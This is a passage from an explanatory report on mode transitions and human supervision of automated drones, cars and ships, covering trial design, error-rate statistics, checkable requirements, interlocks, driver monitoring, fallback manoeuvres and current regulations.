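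Chambers and colleagues listed modes, flight phases, throttle positions, winds, geofence settings and pilot actions, which gave about 160,000 combinations. They ran 700 in simulation with software in place of the pilot. They grouped the results and chose 29 tests for two team members to repeat with a real hand controller and a simulated drone. An app prompted the person at the controls to take each action at the specified time.

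Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic, after initially disagreeing about 12 of them. Five of the 29 tests involved wrong stick positions. In another, switching to Stabilized mode in mid-flight sent the drone up to 377 metres. Three tests used the switch that stops the motors. The drone landed in one, flew home in another, and crashed in the third after a conflict with its autopilot. A pilot who learned the switch's effect from one of these flights would have been wrong about the other two.

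The 19 problematic tests show what a mistake would do, but not how often a pilot would make it, because the researchers picked interesting cases and told people which mistakes to make. Simulation can also miss faults. The same team once had a takeoff fault that appeared in about one in seven real takeoffs but never in the simulator. At the time of publication, the team had repeated only one test in the field, to confirm that a repair worked.

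An expert inspection is cheaper than any of these. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, 13 practitioners each rated two technologies against 14 guidelines, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and wrote down their reasons. Inspection can catch an obvious fault before anyone builds a simulator, but an expert who knows the system may overlook what would confuse a newcomer.

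### What to measure in a trial

A trial can show how often operators make an error, provided the experimenters can recognise one. They have five common ways to find out what an operator knows or does.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the simulation and ask | Knowledge at a chosen moment, which the log can confirm | How the operator would have handled the next few seconds without the interruption |
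| Ask during the task | Speed and accuracy of answers with the display still visible | The knowledge of an operator too busy to answer |
| Eye-tracking | Whether and when the operator looked at something | Whether the operator understood it |
| Questionnaire afterwards | The operator's own opinion | Mistakes the operator never noticed |
| Logged actions | What the operator did and when | The reason, and any confusion that called for no action |

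*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, covers 38 measurement tools. Most have little evidence that they measure what they should. The method with the most evidence is freezing the task and asking operators about the situation, although people find it awkward to use.

The timing of a freeze also matters. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), participants watched videos of drone missions, which the experimenters froze just after a drone had explained its behaviour. Freezing at that point is a good way to test whether people understand an explanation. To test whether they notice a silent mode change, experimenters would have to freeze the video after a change that the drone had not explained.

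Questionnaires can mix knowledge with other things. Wang and colleagues used one called SART, which asks about three matters and usually combines them as follows:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A supervisor who rates their understanding at 15, the demand at 10 and the supply at 18 gets a score of 23. If the airspace becomes busier and the demand rises to 14, the score falls to 19, although the supervisor understands just as much as before. In Wang and colleagues' study, higher demand and lower understanding both contributed to the drone's lower scores. Participants also scored higher when the display included vibration, but the higher scores do not establish that they knew more about the hazards.

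*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. Because good awareness does not guarantee good performance, a trial that aims to reduce mode errors has to count the errors themselves.

Mode errors are hard to count because the same action can have different causes. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a system that requires constant attention to the road. This is a mode error if the driver thinks the car is in a more automated mode, but not if the driver knows the mode and texts anyway. A confused driver may also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts it. Plum and Shi knew of no standard measure of mode awareness for cars and recommend combining several measures.

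Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, though its logic is easy to apply. Suppose the survey drone drops from Position to Altitude mode on a windy day, and the pilot should now correct for drift. The experimenters record the pilot's stick inputs and then ask the pilot which mode the drone is in.

| Pilot's answer | Pilot corrects for drift | Pilot lets the drone drift |
|---|---|---|
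| "Altitude" | Probably understands the mode | Doesn't know the rule, or considers the drift harmless |
| "Position" | Has noticed the drift but not the reason | Probably a mode error |

A trial that recorded only the pilot's stick inputs could not distinguish between the two cells in each column. Another question, such as "What will the drone do if you let go?", would help distinguish a pilot who doesn't know the rule from one who isn't worried. The experimenters should ask the questions after the pilot has had time to act, and after only some of the changes in autonomy level, so that the questions don't remind the pilot what to watch for.

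### How many transitions are enough?

Suppose 24 operators each handle 20 transitions in a simulator, and nobody makes an error in any of the 480. The true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a run of 480 without an error would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − error rate)⁴⁸⁰ = 0.05

This gives an error rate of about 0.6%, or one in 160. Dividing three by the number of transitions gives a quick approximation. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 transitions without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs. One in a thousand is not especially strict, since a company whose drones made 1,000 transitions a day could expect an error every day.

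The calculation assumes that the transitions are independent, which they are not when one person makes 20 of them. An operator who has misunderstood a mode may get it wrong every time, and one who has understood it may always get it right. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of transitions by

1 + (transitions per person − 1) × correlation

where the correlation says how similar one person's results are. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 480 transitions are worth about 166 independent ones, and the plausible error rate rises to 1.8%. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would then take about 8,700 transitions, or more than 430 operators at 20 each. In the extreme case, where each person is either always right or always wrong, the trial has only 24 independent results. Up to 12% of operators could then have the misunderstanding.

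A trial with more operators and fewer transitions per operator would be better, partly because it would reduce the effect of practice, but recruiting and training the operators would cost more.

Small trials are still good at finding common problems. If one operator in ten misunderstands a mode, and the trial tests that mode properly, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 24 operators will show the misunderstanding. If only one in a hundred misunderstands it, the chance is 21%. Analysis is therefore more useful for rare sequences, as long as the analyst has guessed the right misunderstanding. Trials can help with this, because if a participant reveals a mistaken belief, the analyst can include it in the next search.

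### Requirements that can be checked

The results help only if someone has specified what the system must do. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 categories, then tests the categories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources.

Few of these requirements concern transitions. Only 10 of the 361 and 6 of the 448 cover notice of a mode change, and none of those six comes from the aviation sources. The second collection also has only one requirement about recovery from failure, three about starting or restarting the system and four about overriding or shutting it down. Mavridou and colleagues think these low numbers reflect a real gap in how people specify such systems. The numbers do suggest a gap, but one well-written requirement can cover every mode change, and different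 sources could have produced different counts.

The wording may be a bigger problem. A NASA standard in the collection requires a system to "notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations". An abbreviation in the corner of a screen would arguably satisfy that. A designer has to specify which changes count, what the operator will see or hear, and how soon. The table gives invented versions of four requirements from the collection, adapted to the survey drone.

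| Original requirement | Version for the survey drone | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of safety-critical mode changes | Every change that alters who controls height, position or route produces a sound and the new mode's name within half a second | Search all transitions in the rules, then time the signals in the simulator |
| Show whether the person or the system should do a task | In every mode, the display shows who holds the height and who corrects for wind | Inspect each mode |
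| Resume autonomous work after a failure only after a deliberate restart | No sequence leads from a failsafe back to Mission without a command that has no other purpose | Search for such a sequence |
| Let the operator override the automation | One action gives the pilot control in every mode, and the drone drops no more than a metre, wherever the sticks are | Simulate every mode with many stick positions |

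The drone with the ambiguous pause button would pass the original third requirement if a press counted as a deliberate restart, but it would fail the stricter version because of the added details.

Engineers can repeat these checks after every software update with little effort. Requirements about people take more effort to test, so any numbers in them should be ones a trial can check. A manufacturer who promises fewer than one mode error in a thousand transitions would need thousands of transitions to support the claim. A trial of 59 pilots would be enough to show that at least 95% of pilots handle their first low-battery return correctly, if none of the 59 made an error. Each pilot would count only once, so the results would not depend on how similar one person's repeated transitions are.

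## What can be done where displays and training are not enough?

Even a supervisor with a clear display and regular practice will fail in some situations. There may be too little time to respond. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' pooled studies took 2.72 seconds on average to begin responding. The supervisor may be inattentive or impaired, as the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes were. A poor link may deliver an old picture, and during a delay of 0.4 seconds a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 12 metres. A system with learned components may fail to detect that it has reached its limits, and so never signal for help. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that self-driving cars often seem to hit unusual objects that an attentive driver would have noticed immediately.

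In these situations, a remedy has to work even if the person notices nothing.

### Fewer modes and fewer silent changes

The simplest remedy is to have fewer transitions. A system with n modes has up to n × (n − 1) changes between modes, so cutting six modes to four reduces the maximum number of changes an operator could miss from 30 to 12. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had trouble moving between intermediate levels, but they did not test a cockpit with fewer such levels.

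Some vehicle rules already limit transitions between autonomy levels. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. When the driver switches such a system off, the car may not change automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The system must also be off whenever the driver starts the car, regardless of the previous setting.

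However, the regulation keeps the kind of transition that surprised Degani on his rainy drive. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control, which resumes by itself afterwards. After the driver brakes, it resumes only if the driver takes a separate action. The regulation does require the car to show that the system is active, which Degani's car did not.

Removing a mode can also remove a useful intermediate step. If the survey drone had no Altitude mode, it would drop straight from Position to Stabilized when it lost satellite positioning, and the pilot would have to hold height as well as correct for wind. Giving two modes the same name, as with RETARD on flight 1951, does not remove a mode.

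### Interlocks

An *interlock* blocks a command until a condition holds, such as the two levers at Nogales being in matching positions. An interlock can delay an urgent takeover, and it is reliable only if its sensor readings are accurate. The first console at Nogales had locked up, so an interlock that compared the levers might have used an old reading from that console.

Regulation 171 requires interlocks only for switching automation on. The system may activate only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver's attention, and the system has detected no dangerous fault and no sign that it is outside its limits. The driver can switch it off at any time, and overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. This suits a car because the steering wheel usually turns with the front wheels, so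 their positions already match when the driver takes over. A drone's sticks can be in any position when the pilot takes over, so a drone also needs a check before it switches to manual control.

Ships raise a different problem, because several people in different places may be able to steer. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in 2026. The code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, calls for systems that prevent two locations from having control at once. Both the ship and the remote centre should show which location has control. Limiting control to one location creates a hazard if that location stops working, so the code also calls for a way to transfer control during a failure at the centre.

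### Monitoring the operator's attention

Regulation 171 requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is looking at the road. The table shows what happens when a driver looks away and never looks back, with each step at the latest time the 2024 text allows.

| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
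| 8 s | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take control immediately | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begins to bring the car to a stop | 540 m |

If the driver looks away when a stationary car is 200 metres ahead, the two cars would collide in 6.7 seconds. The first warning would leave the driver 1.7 seconds to react, which is less than the average takeover time. The regulation also requires automatic emergency braking, which might still prevent the crash or make it less severe. A manufacturer can make the warning come earlier, but drivers who are warned about every glance at a mirror or road sign may stop taking the warnings seriously.

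Another weakness is that the car may treat a driver as attentive again after a look at the road of as little as 0.2 seconds. If that were the only test, someone could read a phone for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip, watching the road 4% of the time. The regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose how. It also states that current monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly measure whether the driver is thinking about the road.

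It is hard to say how much monitoring helps. DeGuzman gave every driver in her simulator experiment a monitor, so her results show only the effect of training. Drivers may also start to wait for the monitor's warning instead of deciding for themselves when to look up, a habit Casner and Hutchins described with other alarms.

If one person supervises ten drones, the designer would first have to define what counts as attention. A supervisor looking closely at one drone is attentive, but would still miss a silent change on another.

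### Systems that ask for help early

A system that can estimate its own performance could alert the operator before it fails. Regulation 171 requires a warning "with appropriate lead time" when the car detects that it is approaching one of its limits. The manufacturer has to list any limits the car cannot detect and persuade the approval authority that the system is safe despite them. The IMO code similarly calls for an alert when an essential system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

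Learned components are the hardest case, because a component that misses an object may also report high confidence that nothing is there. Suppose the survey drone's image recogniser scores its confidence that each landing spot is clear, and the drone prompts the pilot to check when the score is low. In 1,000 landings, the recogniser misses a person at the spot 20 times. The table compares two score thresholds for prompting the pilot.

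| Threshold | Missed people the pilot is asked about | Missed people with no request | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only when very unsure | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Ask when slightly unsure | 16 | 4 | 300 |

The system interrupts the pilot 200 more times to reduce silent failures, and some still occur. In a fleet, the extra requests would also lengthen the queue. An operator who is already busy for 15 of every 20 minutes could not keep up if the drones sent requests twice as often and each took as long to handle as before.

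The experiments with confidence labels are only partly relevant, because they tested whether people make good use of a confidence level that the researchers chose, not whether a machine can estimate its own confidence.

A second sensor of a different type can catch some of the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. If the camera shows an empty field but a laser detects something a metre high, the drone has grounds to query the operator. The designer still has to decide what the system does while the sensors disagree. With the master override selected, the Watchkeeper's computer ignored both altimeters when they disagreed, which made it possible for the computer to detect a touchdown falsely.

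### When nobody responds

If the person doesn't respond, the system has to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which under Regulation 171 means bringing the car to a safe stop. If a driver faints while the car is moving at 30 metres a second, the car could travel 540 metres before the manoeuvre begins, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² would take another 150 metres.

The stopped car then becomes a hazard itself, like the one the BlueCruise driver hit in San Antonio. Regulation 171 partly addresses this. If a car's assistance system can propose lane changes, the car must be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during such a stop on a motorway, when possible and safe. In a city there may be no such lane, and a stopped car can block emergency vehicles, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

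A drone has more options, but each can go wrong. Hovering gives the pilot time to respond but drains the battery, so a drone that waits five minutes may no longer be able to reach an empty field. A drone returning home may hit a power line on the way. Descending immediately is dangerous over a crowd, and a drone that has lost its position estimate may be unable to determine where it will land. The pilot can reduce the risk before takeoff by choosing a route that always has an empty landing area within reach.

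The manoeuvre also needs working equipment, which the Nogales drone no longer had. The IMO code calls for predefined responses that a ship's operators can test in advance. Depending on the risk, more than one independent response should be available at any time. A ship that normally holds its position with its engines might need an anchor as an alternative, though an anchor works only in shallow enough water.

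Frizell and Weir warn that an automatic backup system can make recovery harder. If the backup tries to fix the problem and fails, the operator steps in later, with more damage to deal with and less understanding of how it happened. Alerting the operator early, even while the backup is still handling the problem, would help.

### Should designers avoid the middle levels?

Frizell and Weir would skip the intermediate levels of autonomy where possible. In a paper for BMT, a British consultancy, they adapt the SAE driving levels to warships. They base their argument on general findings about people and machines and did no experiment of their own. They describe Level 3 as a machine in control with a person monitoring it. They object that people monitor badly and that the machine is likely to fail suddenly and in the most difficult situations.

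At Level 4, the machine works alone under certain conditions. Frizell and Weir think this is workable for cars, because a car can plan a handover for the end of the motorway and pull over if the driver isn't ready. A warship under attack, however, may have to hand control to its crew without notice. Level 4 also saves little labour if the machine can seldom work alone, and if it usually can, the crew lose the skills they need when it can't.

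One recommendation is to keep each function at Level 2 or below, where the operator is in control, or to let it run entirely alone. If it runs alone, designers have to accept that nobody will step in when it fails. This is easier to accept if the ship can do without the function for a while, or if failures are very rare.

Their advice is less clear than it looks, because BlueCruise drivers, at SAE Level 2, already have to do the monitoring they object to at Level 3. Keeping a system at Level 2 therefore does not guarantee that the person stays active, and a designer would do better to ask what the person is doing from minute to minute.

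Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, takes the opposite view in Seapower's *Analyst*. He argues that developers should build more uncrewed vehicles for the "messy middle" between full autonomy and remote control, where commanders can vary how much people intervene. Some US Navy vessels that were supposed to work alone for months needed maintenance and fuel after about a week. He also argues that a surveillance drone could help target missiles if people operated its sensors and told it where to go. Clark puts 90% of the Pentagon's missions in this middle, but the article gives no basis for the figure. The vessels' problem also seems to have been mechanical endurance, which is weak evidence of how well they made decisions.

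The two sides agree more than they seem to. Clark's operators would be directing sensors and choosing routes, and Frizell and Weir would probably accept that kind of active work. Endsley and Kaber's experiment supports both sides, since people recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. They disagree about whether a machine can be good enough to finish a task alone. Frizell and Weir think it can for some well-chosen functions, while Clark expects people to be needed in most missions.

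Hepworth and colleagues propose a third arrangement for military robots, "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works within them. They argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" is based on machines with little autonomy and operators who manage every detail. Meaningful human command resembles calling a play and has the same weakness: the machine may meet a situation the instructions didn't cover. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines as only partly able to follow several principles of this style of command.

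For the survey drone, the time available seems a better guide than the autonomy level to whether the pilot or the drone should handle a task. Nobody can step in quickly enough if the drone stops balancing itself in a gust, so the drone has to handle that alone. But a pilot who has been planning the route could reasonably choose between two landing fields with ten minutes of battery left.

### What the rules require

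Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does all the driving while the system is active. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

Regulation 171 has been in force since September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that regulators adopted a further series of amendments in June 2026, so the warning times in the 2024 text may change.

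US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. Hepworth and colleagues cite its 2023 update, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A missile battery with an automatic mode seems to fit this definition even if its crew normally approves every shot.

The IMO code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes it as non-mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

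| Rule | What it requires of transitions | What it leaves to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | A safe handover to the driver, a stop if the driver doesn't respond, and an override at any time | The roads and weather in which the system offers to drive, within the regulation's limits |
| Regulation 171 | A display of whether assistance is active, warnings about detected limits, and a stop if the driver stays inattentive | How early to warn about a limit, and how to prevent mode confusion |
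| Directive 3000.09 | Designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Which autonomy levels to offer, and how to signal a change between them |
| IMO code | Written procedures and criteria for changing modes, a simple and immediate override, and a fallback if the link becomes too poor | The modes, the criteria and the fallbacks, subject to approval by the ship's flag state |

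In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum also adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation requires makers to present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. This is close to Frizell and Weir's second option, since the maker has to show that the system can drive without a human to take over.

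The rules are least specific about time. The IMO code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" before a person takes control, but leaves the exact time to the ship's operating plan. It also says crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over automated functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", which no plan can guarantee. An authority could at least ask for a trial in which operators take over without warning while busy with something else, and compare the slowest takeover with the time the ship would have before it hit something.
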